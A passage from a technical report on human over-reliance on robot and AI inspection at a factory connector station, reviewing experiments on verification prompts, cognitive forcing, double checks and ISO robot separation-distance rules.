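The message group also got more results right than the group without cues (72% against 60%), but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. The gap is about as large as the shares of manual inspections would predict. In the storm, manual inspections were right 86% of the time and automatic ones 50%, so accuracy should be about 73% with 63% of inspections done by hand and about 58% with 22%. The cue therefore probably improved accuracy, and the difference was probably not significant because the groups were small and each person contributed only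 six checkpoints.

However, 78 of the 194 people recruited (40%) accidentally steered the drone far from the route and ran out of time, which left 116 for the analysis. Losing people after random assignment can make groups less comparable. If each group began with about 39 people, the message group kept three-quarters of its members and the triangle group fewer than half. The remaining members of all five groups chose manual inspection about equally often in good weather, which is some evidence that the groups were still comparable. But the people who could not keep the drone on its route may also have had the least attention to spare for a cue. The result is therefore better evidence about people who are coping with their main task than about workers who are struggling to keep up.

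Okamura and Yamada suggest that the written message worked best because it contained the word "choice", which linked the warning to something the person could do differently. This is plausible, but the message was also the only cue that used words. To isolate the effect of the wording, they would have needed to compare it with another written message, such as "Caution". The tone also had to be heard over the thunder and the noise of the drone.

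The message took several checkpoints to change people's habits. It appeared for 45% of its group at the tenth checkpoint, between 28% and 38% at the next four, and only 7% at the fifteenth. The experiment ended too soon to show whether the final drop would have lasted.

### Warnings before the work starts

A factory could also warn workers once, at the start of a shift. Vicente and Matute tested this kind of warning in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), using an invented medical task in three experiments. Participants judged whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones while an AI recommended an answer. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, always on the same type, in which one colour had a narrow majority.

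In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misjudged 29% of these ten samples. Those who read that 80% of its recommendations were correct misjudged 20%, and those who read that 20% were wrong misjudged 13%. The difference between the two wordings was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that mentioning errors works better than mentioning successes. The only significant difference between groups was that students who read "20% wrong" did better than the uninformed students in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

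In the second experiment, which had 198 participants, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes cut errors on the critical samples from about 30% to 17% while the AI was advising. In the third experiment, with 243 people, the same warning made no significant difference during that phase (32% against 35%). A group that worked without the AI misjudged only 4% of the same samples, so even people who had read the warning probably did far worse with the AI's advice than they would have alone.

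The participants' estimates help explain why general warnings do so little. In the first experiment, the uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%, but still followed many of its wrong recommendations. A person can know that a machine is wrong one time in six without knowing which recommendations are wrong. A message at the connector station should therefore name the batch that causes trouble and the part of the joint to examine, rather than remind the worker that robots make mistakes.

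### Asking for more than a click

A one-click confirmation holds the unit until the worker responds, so it counts as a verification request. But the click gives no information about the joint, because the worker can press the button without examining it. With the old connectors, where the arm misjudges 2 joints in 1,000, a worker who presses "Confirm" every time will be right about 99.8% of the time, and would look like an excellent inspector in the station's records.

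The effect of a request also depends on what happens if the worker doesn't respond. If the unit passes when the time runs out, the request only prompts the worker to check and delays the unit. If the unit stays in the fixture until the worker responds, the worker soon learns that pressing the button is the quickest way to restart the line. Requiring a click may still be useful when a fault is obvious at a glance and the worker only needs a reason to look up, but a badly seated connector looks the same as a properly seated one.

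A request can instead name the evidence the worker must examine. Whether this helps depends on how easy the evidence is to use. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. At the station, a gauge within reach and two marked measuring points would meet that condition. If the request sent the worker to a bench across the room, checking would take too much effort, and many workers would probably look for a way to avoid it.

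The evidence should also come from a source that does not share the robot's weakness. The glossy coating interferes with the arm's camera, so its photograph of the joint may mislead the worker in just the cases that matter. A gauge touches the latch, so its reading does not depend on how the surface reflects light.

For the same reason, the arm's confidence is a poor substitute for evidence. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) examined what people do when a machine displays its uncertainty in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. Their 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that got four wrong. Before answering, they could open links in the model's response or search the web. A quarter saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole response, a score for each step of the reasoning, or individual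 words shaded by uncertainty.

Participants who saw scores for each step checked less themselves. They opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Shading individual words did not significantly change how much people checked, but it raised their agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Neither display significantly changed the accuracy of the final answers, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

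The most likely explanation is that people treated the step scores as a check the system had already done for them. The experiment does not prove that the level of detail reduced checking, because the version with step scores also rearranged the response into a diagram of arguments for and against. Less checking did not lead to worse answers, perhaps because the questions were so hard that a web search did not help much. Still, the result is good reason for a designer not to assume that a more detailed confidence display will prompt more checks. Language models often report high confidence in wrong answers, as Villavicencio and colleagues point out, and a camera might do the same when a new coating causes errors.

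### Making the worker judge first

Some requests withhold the machine's answer until the person has thought about the problem. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system to make people think before accepting a machine's answer. Doctors and pilots used similar techniques, such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs", before researchers applied them to AI.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early test. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. The analysis covers 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs. In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to click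 to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it and then revise if they wished, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

When the AI was wrong, people accepted the ingredient it had picked 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with forcing. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with forcing, but people who had no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions. Forcing therefore recovered only 19 of the 41 percentage points lost to bad advice.

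Forcing also seems to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The 19-point gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. But people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, which is not a significant difference. They must therefore have done about 5 points worse on the questions where the AI was right, presumably because they sometimes rejected good advice. On these rough figures, forcing would improve results only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five.

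The connector arm is wrong much less often than that, even on the glossy batch. Asking the worker to judge joints by eye before seeing the arm's result could therefore do more harm than good, unless a gauge can settle any disagreement.

Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped people more if they scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how motivated someone is to think hard. *AI Watchdog* cites a later experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on these judgements, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. If the workers at the station who check least are also those who least enjoy thinking hard, forcing may help them the least.

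### Questions about a machine's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing designs for a task in which a machine plans several steps and then carries them out. The task was office writing, but it is closer to a robot's work than a single recommendation is. Each of the 214 participants reviewed five AI-generated plans and the documents based on them, including an analysis of product reviews and a set of meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, either a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps.

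Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. They then went through their group's version of the request, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The four groups did the following:

| Group | People | What they had to do before the second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan |
| What-if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed |
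| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if questions |

Ghosh and colleagues counted participants as over-relying if, in their feedback, they accepted work that contained an error. Over-reliance was least common in the assumptions group and most common in the what-if group, a significant difference. But no group that answered questions differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't show that answering either question works better than clicking.

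The paper's appendix appears to contradict even that result. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it lists the assumptions group as the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. The most likely explanation is a labelling mistake. The adjustment reverses the ranking of all four groups, and the documents with errors change from the hardest to the easiest. The appendix also describes the assumptions question as making mistakes less likely. If its percentages are error rates, accuracy was 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the control group. Even then, the difference between these two groups is significant in one of the appendix's tests but not in another. For a factory, the assumptions question is a promising idea that needs its own trial.

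The questions did not seem to burden participants much. Average workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, though participants found answering both sets of questions more mentally demanding than answering the assumptions question alone. They also rated the combination the most helpful, even though it did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so asking workers which request they find most helpful is not a reliable way to choose one. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried the single-question versions and the plain click, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if questions, which one participant called "more mental work than I expected".

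At the connector station, an assumptions question might be "What has to be true for the camera's result to be right?" One answer is that the connector has the coating the camera was set up for. The question would be useful when a new batch arrives, because a worker who noticed the gloss might report it before the arm had misjudged many joints. Asking it for every unit would be pointless, because the answer would be the same throughout the batch.

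In Holbrook and colleagues' simulated drone mission, people who gave their own answer first did not always stick to it. A station that asks for the worker's judgement first should therefore record it before showing the arm's verdict, and settle any disagreement with a measurement instead of just asking the worker to reconsider.

### Giving the task back for a while

The most demanding design has the worker do the robot's step by hand. The classic example is *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), which tested this as a remedy for poor monitoring. In a flight simulation, participants handled tracking and fuel management themselves while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when the automation failed. Each person completed three 30-minute sessions.

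All the groups detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes, while in another group only those who had monitored the automation poorly up to that point did so. The control groups kept the task automated throughout. After the automation resumed, both groups with a manual period detected significantly more of its failures.

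The version for people who monitored poorly closely resembles detecting over-reliance and responding to it, except that the machine was a simulated engine monitor rather than a physical robot. The experiment also does not show why the manual period helped. It may have reminded people what normal engine readings looked like, or it may have broken the monotony.

The simulated automation failed often enough for the researchers to score each person's detection within 40 minutes. In a factory, the arm would average less than one error per shift on the old connectors, so the station would have to decide who should take over based on another sign of poor monitoring, such as a gauge that has not left its holder for an hour.

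Manual work, such as ten minutes of pressing in connectors, is meant to make the worker more alert to faults in later units, whereas a request to measure a suspect joint can catch a fault in that unit. Manual work therefore suits a worker whose attention has drifted, but it doesn't check a doubtful unit already in the fixture. It also requires a clear handover, in which the arm parks out of reach and stays there until the worker deliberately returns the task. A worker with a hand in the fixture must never be unsure whose turn it is.

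### A request for the glossy batch

Suppose the station is running the glossy connectors, and the worker has not used the gauge for the last 40 units. The arm has just pressed in the connector on unit 212 and photographed it, but has not yet passed or rejected the unit. The detector raises an alert, and the following request appears. Researchers have not tested this exact design, but it combines the more promising features of designs they have tested.

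| Part of the request | What happens at the station |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Unit 212: measure both latches. The camera often misjudges glossy connectors." |
| Evidence shown | A drawing with the two measuring points marked, and the largest acceptable gap at each (0.2 mm). The arm's photograph and verdict stay off the screen. |
| Answer required | Two readings, which the gauge sends to the station directly. A "Cannot measure" button is the only alternative. |
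| Arm while waiting | Stopped and clear of the fixture, with the unit still in place |
| Default | After 60 seconds without both readings, the unit counts as unchecked. Once the worker's hands are clear, the arm moves it to a separate tray. When the tray holds three units, the line pauses and a supervisor gets a call. |

The request includes what the worker should do and why this batch needs it. Many alerts would be false alarms, so the message describes the connectors rather than accusing the worker of neglecting their checks. That description is true even when the alert is wrong about the worker.

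The worker cannot satisfy the request by pressing a button out of habit, because the station needs two readings from the gauge. The readings also decide the outcome, so the worker never has to choose between their own impression and the robot's result. If either gap is larger than 0.2 mm, the station rejects the unit regardless of the arm's result. If the worker presses "Cannot measure", the unit goes to the tray.

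After the second reading, the screen shows the arm's verdict next to the result. The people in the drone experiment never received this kind of feedback, and without it a worker cannot learn how far to trust the arm on a new batch. About one request in ten would show that the arm's verdict was wrong on the glossy connectors, compared with about one in 500 on the old ones, so the requests should stop when the glossy batch runs out.

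## Whether required checks catch the robot's errors

For the glossy batch, the worker has to take two gauge readings, so the station can detect whether they did. Many checks don't produce such readings. When a worker has to inspect a part by eye, the station can hold the part in front of them but can't ensure that they notice a defect.

### Checking circuit boards after a robot

The closest test of such a check with a robot is a laboratory experiment in circuit-board inspection. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) compared people who inspected the boards alone with people who double-checked a robot's inspection. The analysis covers 42 students aged 22 to 30, who each spent about 90 minutes searching the same 320 images for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images started out blurred, and participants used the mouse to sharpen one small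 square at a time. This let the program record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took.

All the participants first watched a robot arm called Panda hold a camera over a tray of boards. About half then inspected unmarked images alone. The researchers told the others that they were on a team with Panda and would double-check its results. These participants saw red marks around the defects Panda had supposedly found, and had to mark any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. Panda hadn't actually inspected anything, and the researchers had scripted the marks.

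The images came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks but left 5 of the 24 in the last block unmarked. On average, people working with Panda found 3.3 of those five, and people working alone found 4.2. Results varied more among those working with Panda, so their average probably combines some people who found nearly all five with others who found very few.

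The two groups otherwise looked alike. Both uncovered roughly 90% of the image area and sped up from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to about 11 in the last two. Both reported putting in a lot of effort, feeling responsible for the task and doing a very good job. The statistical comparisons of area and time leave out the last block, where the missed defects were, but average search times were about the same there too.

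The evidence for the difference in detection is not strong, because it rests on five defects in a single block. The reported p-value of .029 also appears to come from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. This choice is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but a two-sided test would give about .06, just above the usual threshold of .05. The participants were students new to the work, and a partition separated them from the robot. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Onnasch says motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. That would make the problem worse in a factory, but the experiment did not test this.

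### Looking without seeing

The researchers were looking for social loafing, putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. Earlier evidence on whether people loaf with machines was mixed. Cymek and colleagues describe a study in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls alone, with another person or with a robot. Performance did not differ across the three conditions, although those working with the robot tended to report the least effort. *Idle Minds* (2025) likewise reports that the effect of AI on loafing in teams varies, partly with people's confidence in their own knowledge.

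In the circuit-board experiment, the expected drop in search time and area did not appear. The researchers suggest that people working with Panda kept searching as before but paid less attention to what they uncovered. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing", and they found more direct evidence of it using a simulated life-support system. Of the 18 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to refute it.

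How long participants spent on each reading helps explain how this happened. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted it, while those who accepted it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. The two groups had spent about the same time per reading during that earlier period. A slowdown therefore shows that someone has noticed a problem, but speed on sound units doesn't predict who would miss one.

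Manzey and colleagues also give more detail on the 2010 experiment, in which 5 of the 11 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. The researchers stopped the simulation right after each person's decision and asked what they had seen. Four of the five could not recall it correctly. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. Of the 77 people who caught the error, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

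At the connector station, an eye tracker could confirm that the worker had looked at both latches for four seconds, but not that they would have noticed a gap. Asking the worker would not settle this either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked a software agent's work using a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. To find out whether checks work, a factory has to measure how many faults they catch, either by re-inspecting a sample of approved units or by planting faults.

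The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result without any loafing. People often miss targets that seldom appear, an effect that *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes in baggage screening and mammography. People working alone had 24 defects to find in every block, while those working with Panda had checked 240 images with no unmarked defects before the robot first missed one. They may have searched less well because the robot left them almost nothing to find, not because they saw it as a teammate. A group that worked alone on boards with very few defects would have helped separate the two explanations.

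If workers miss the robot's faults because faults are rare, reminding them that they share responsibility for the result will probably do little. They would need to come across faults more often.

### How much a second check adds

Even an inattentive check removes most of the robot's errors. A defect escapes only if the robot misses it and the person then misses it too:

share of defects that escape = share the robot misses × share of those that the person also misses

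The robot, Panda, missed 5 of 96 defects, or 5.2%. People working alone missed about 15% of those five defects, while people working with Panda missed 34%. Having a person check Panda's work would reduce the share of all defects missed to about 1.8% if they checked as well as the people working with it, or about 0.8% if they checked as well as the people working alone.

The required check catches about two-thirds of the defects the robot misses. Together, the person and the robot also missed far fewer defects than people working alone, who missed about 20%. But a factory that predicted its missed defects from how well people inspect alone would let through more than twice as many as it expected.

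The usual mistake in plans for human verification is to multiply error rates that were measured separately. If two inspectors each find 70% of defects and their errors are independent, together they will find 91%, because both will miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But a person may check less carefully when a robot has already checked, so the error rate measured when they worked alone may not apply.

Multiplication also overstates the benefit if the same defects are hard for both. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 faulty joints are hard to spot and the other 900 are easy:

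| | Hard joints (100) | Easy joints (900) | All joints (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the arm | 43 | 9 | 52 (5.2%) |
| Worker's miss rate | 64% | 10% | 15.4% |
| Missed by both | 27.5 | 0.9 | 28.4 (2.8%) |

Multiplying the overall miss rates, 5.2% and 15.4%, gives an estimate of eight escaped faulty joints. About 28 will escape, because most of the faulty joints that get past the arm are hard ones. The estimate is too low even if the worker checks as carefully as they would alone.

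This problem did not arise in the circuit-board experiment, because the researchers chose which defects Panda would miss. People working alone found about 85% of those five defects, compared with 80% of defects overall, so the five were not unusually hard to find. If a real camera missed mainly the faintest defects, and people also struggled to see them, both the 0.8% and 1.8% figures would be too optimistic.

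The overlap between human and robot errors can also be small. Cymek and colleagues point out that people can often recognise fine cracks, and dust specks that look like cracks, where robotic vision makes mistakes. Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy* describes an airport-screening experiment in which combining two people's independent judgements improved the detection of rare objects, as did pairing people whose response patterns were least alike. These findings are another reason to prefer the gauge to the arm's photograph.

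Hospitals' long experience with required double checks shows how easily the checks lose their independence. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) summarises a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues of nurses giving medication. The nurses complied with mandatory double-checking more than 90% of the time, but their checks were truly independent in only 1% of administrations. Mandatory checks had no significant association with medication errors. When nurses chose to double-check drugs that did not require it, errors fell by a small but significant amount.

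Perhaps the nurses chose cases they already had doubts about. If so, the result supports requesting checks selectively, though the two kinds of check may also have involved different drugs and circumstances. The result also shows that a high completion rate is a poor measure of a verification system. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a documented check was not necessarily independent or attentive.

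Wider reviews have not settled whether a second check helps. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. McMullan et al. (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed industries outside healthcare and found a small number of studies, which did not show that two-person checks detect errors better. But most of the comparative medication studies did not define independent checking or examine how closely staff followed it, so their results may not reflect how well double checks work when done properly.

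### Hiding the first verdict

Researchers have tested three remedies for weak second checks: hiding the first verdict, exposing people to failures in training, and giving individual feedback. The tests involved pairs of people or software aids, but not robots.

Cymek ran two experiments with human inspectors to study the effect of showing or hiding the first inspector's verdict. Participants worked under slight time pressure, searching 320 simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise. One image in ten contained an E. Some participants worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

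In the first experiment (60 people analysed), inspection was blinded, so second inspectors did not see the first inspector's results. In the second (57 analysed), it was nonblinded, and second inspectors saw marks supposedly made by their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks, which were correct for three blocks and then disappeared in the fourth, leaving nine targets unmarked. In the table, the blinded results are averages over all four blocks, and the nonblinded detection results come from the fourth.

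| Inspector | Blinded: targets found out of 9 | Nonblinded: targets found out of 9 | Nonblinded: seconds per image | Nonblinded: false alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 3.58 | 3.21 | 7.62 | 1.58 |
| First of two | 4.47 | 4.00 | 8.89 | 3.84 |
| Second of two | 4.10 | 3.05 | 7.02 | 0.42 |
| Both combined | 6.38 | 6.06 | 16.04 | 4.28 |

With blinded inspection, both inspectors knew that someone else would search the same images, but neither differed significantly from people working alone in search time, area searched or targets found. Together they found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 73%, so these pairs got nearly the full benefit of a second check.

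In nonblinded inspection, where second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they spent significantly less time per image than first inspectors and raised far fewer false alarms. They did not differ significantly from people working alone in time, area searched or targets found, so seeing the marks did less harm than in the circuit-board experiment. They may have become more alert when all the marks disappeared, because the area they searched held steady or rose slightly in the last block while the other groups' fell. In the last block of the circuit-board experiment, Panda still marked 19 of 24 defects, so participants had little reason to suspect that it was missing any.

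The combined scores do not clearly favour either method. In the last block, pairs found 70% of the targets with blinded inspection and 67% with nonblinded inspection. Cymek formed these pairs by combining the results of people who had worked separately, and the nonblinded second inspectors never saw their partner's actual marks. The scores therefore do not measure how often a second inspector would overlook a target because a real partner had left it unmarked.

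A 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, summarised by Cymek, gives a stronger argument for hiding the verdict. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner checked much less than people working alone and were worse at detecting faults. When the verdicts were hidden, neither inspector checked less. This fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The connector worker also has a competing manual task, fitting cables between checks.

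Hiding the robot's verdict has drawbacks. In the blinded experiment, pairs raised 3.0 false alarms over the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. A worker who cannot see the robot's marks also has to search the whole part. At the connector station, the arm would have to present the units it had marked for rejection as well as those it had passed, because otherwise the worker would know that every unit presented had passed. That would add work, but the worker would also find faults more often, which could counter the effect of faults being rare.

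People who worked alone in the circuit-board experiment also searched without seeing the robot's marks, but they believed nobody else was inspecting their boards. Their result of 4.2 out of five is therefore only a rough guide to how well people would do in a blinded check after a robot.

### Letting people see failures in training

Workers could also learn about a robot's errors by seeing them. Bahner and colleagues tested this in the life-support simulation experiment described earlier. All 23 students heard in training that the aid could fail, but only about half saw it fail, when the alarm missed two of ten faults.

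When the alarm missed another fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures in training. By the alarm's second miss, the difference had almost disappeared, at 22% against 18%, presumably because everyone had now seen it fail. The sample was very small, but the large initial difference suggests that experiencing one failure helps people catch later ones more than a warning does.

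The benefit did not extend to other kinds of error. The group that had learned not to depend on the alarm accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end of the session about as often as the other group. Training at the connector station should therefore include both joints that the arm wrongly passes and joints that it wrongly rejects, rather than one memorable failure.

People who have seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis seem less likely to accept another. In the 2010 experiment, only two of the 44 students who saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session accepted one at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen no failure. Manzey and colleagues report that trust gradually recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but that checking stayed almost complete during sessions of up to two hours. It is unknown whether the effect on checking would last through a month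 of correct diagnoses.

Studies with physical robots have measured how failures affect people's trust, but not whether they improve checking. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people worked with a robot that failed repeatedly, and trust fell less when the failures were all of the same kind than when they varied. Varied failures might therefore make a stronger impression in training, but a worker who trusts the arm less will not necessarily find more bad joints.

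### Giving people feedback on their own checks

People may also check more carefully when they expect feedback on their own performance. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system alone or with a human partner, alongside other tasks. Those who worked with a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did.

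Individual feedback is less certain to help someone working with a robot. People who checked Panda's boards said they already felt responsible and were trying hard, so a lack of accountability may not have been the problem. Feedback could still help by showing them that their search was less effective than they thought.

At the connector station, that feedback should report how many faulty joints the worker caught, not how many checks they completed. Counting checks would reward workers for looking, which the people working with Panda already did. A supervisor could measure a sample of approved units with the gauge and show the worker any bad joint they had missed. But if the arm misjudges only 2 joints in 1,000, a sample of 50 units will usually contain no errors, so workers would wait a long time for useful feedback unless the factory also planted faults.

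## Slowing, separating or stopping the robot instead of asking

A verification request works only if the worker carries it out properly. A physical safeguard also protects a worker who is tired, distracted or convinced that the arm never fails. At the connector station, a trigger could switch on four kinds of safeguard:

| Safeguard | What the arm does | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | Moves at 0.25 m/s, for example, instead of 1 m/s | Hard impacts, and movements too quick to dodge |
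| Greater separation | Starts slowing while the worker is still farther away | Contact with someone who reaches in without looking |
| Withheld step | Postpones a hazardous step, such as pressing in a connector, while the worker is within reach | Crushed fingers |
| Protective stop | Stops, but keeps its place in the program so that work can resume | Contact caused by the arm's movement |

### How much distance an arm needs

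Many robots that work near people use speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance between the person and the robot, and the robot slows or stops before the gap becomes too small. The smallest acceptable gap is the protective separation distance, S_p. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, explain the formula for it from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

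S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table gives the distance for an arm at full and at reduced speed. Most of the values come from Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), who tested safety controllers on an industrial arm in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. The person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, and the arm takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². Braking therefore takes 0.4 seconds from 1 m/s and 0.1 seconds from 0.25 m/s. A single margin of 0.25 m replaces the last three terms.

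| Term | Meaning | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the arm reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) = 0.88 m | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.1) = 0.40 m |
| S_r | Distance the arm covers before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.15 = 0.15 m | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.04 m |
| S_s | Distance the arm covers while braking | 1² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 0.20 m | 0.25² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 0.01 m |
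| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it, plus the uncertainty in the person's position and in the robot's | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.48 m | 0.70 m |

Cutting the arm's speed to a quarter roughly halves the distance. Most of the reduction (0.48 of the 0.78 m) is because the person has less time to walk towards the arm before it stops.

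The required distance never falls below 0.49 m, however slowly the arm moves, because the person can keep walking during the arm's reaction time. Under these assumptions, the arm cannot move at all while the worker is fitting cables closer to it than that. The station would then need another method, such as power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps its force and pressure low.

An arm can also slow down gradually as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells with an inner protective field, where the arm stops, and an outer warning field. Between the two boundaries, the arm's speed rises in a straight line from zero to normal:

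share of normal speed = (d − d₀) ÷ (d₁ − d₀)

Here d is the distance to the person, d₀ is the edge of the protective field and d₁ is the edge of the warning field. With d₀ at 0.5 m and d₁ at 1.5 m, an arm whose normal speed is 1 m/s would move at 0.5 m/s when the worker was 1 m away. Those settings satisfy the formula above at every distance. When a trigger fired, the station could move d₁ out to 2.5 m, so that the arm would slow to half speed at 1.5 m instead of 1 m. The protective field, where the arm stops, would stay the same.

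At some stations, a trigger that slows the robot would add little because safety limits already keep it slow. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that robots near people typically run at one constant speed, chosen for the worst collision possible at that workplace. Speed and separation monitoring can also slow a robot severely. In a long simulation by Parma and colleagues, a robot with standard monitoring averaged only 15% of its planned speed.

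### What the 2025 standard requires

Both parts of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, were revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the complete application, including the tools, workpieces and program. Part 2 incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066 and no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be verified as collaborative. For example, an arm that is safe with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade.

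Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the new editions with those of 2011. The earlier Part 2 listed speed and separation monitoring as a method but gave no details. The new Part 2 has a clause on it and gives the formulas for the separation distance in a binding annex. It also defines reduced speed as at most 250 mm/s, which is the slower speed in the table above. It includes monitored standstill, in which a safety function checks that a stopped robot stays still.

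The new Part 1 sets how reliable safety functions must be for each class of robot. Class I covers small, slow and weak robots. A robot belongs to Class II if its arm weighs more than 10 kg, it can exert more than 50 N, or it can move faster than 250 mm/s. Safety functions on Class II robots must reach performance level d or safety integrity level 2, both of which mean less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Part 2 also requires the safety settings to be protected against unauthorised changes, with checksums to confirm the configuration.

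### Adding caution without removing protection

No published detector of over-reliance comes close to that reliability. Even the fairly accurate detector in the earlier example missed 16% of over-reliant moments. A station can still use such a detector safely if it can only make the arm more cautious:

speed limit = the lower of the certified limit and the trigger's limit

A false alarm from the detector slows the arm unnecessarily. The certified limit still protects the worker if the detector misses a case of over-reliance.

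Relaxing the certified limit would be dangerous. Suppose the worker seemed attentive, so the station let the arm keep moving at 1 m/s with the worker only 0.70 m away. If the worker then stepped towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the two could collide after about 0.28 seconds, while the arm was still moving at almost 0.7 m/s.

An uncertain estimate can weaken protection. In a proposal by Himmelsbach and colleagues, thermal cameras tell people from automated vehicles so that a robot can keep a smaller distance from vehicles. The program might mistake a vehicle with a hot motor for a person, which would only slow the robot unnecessarily, but mistaking a person for a vehicle could injure someone. With the wider-angle of their two cameras, readings from a person 2.5 m or more away resembled those from an empty room. The program would then treat that person as a vehicle and leave out S_h, the largest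 term in the separation distance.

A factory also cannot shorten the protective distance just because a trigger has slowed the arm. If ordinary software reduces the speed to 0.25 m/s, a bug could return it to 1 m/s, so the station still needs a protective distance of 1.48 m. The shorter distance of 0.70 m is acceptable only if a certified safety function enforces the lower speed. The trigger should therefore send its requests to the ordinary motion controller and have no access to the safety settings.

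### Where the arm should stop

Stopping a robot partway through an action can create a new hazard (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026, *Physical AI Safety*). In the pouring experiment by Campagna and colleagues, an arm that stopped with its beaker tilted would have kept pouring. An arm holding a heavy part may drop it if the gripper loses power, and an arm that stops while pressing on a worker's hand may keep the hand trapped.

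Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how each step should end if something interrupts it. This is the step's exit state. Suitable exit states might look like this:

| What the arm is doing | Problem with freezing there | Exit state |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a part above the bench | The part may fall | Part lowered onto the nearest support, gripper open |
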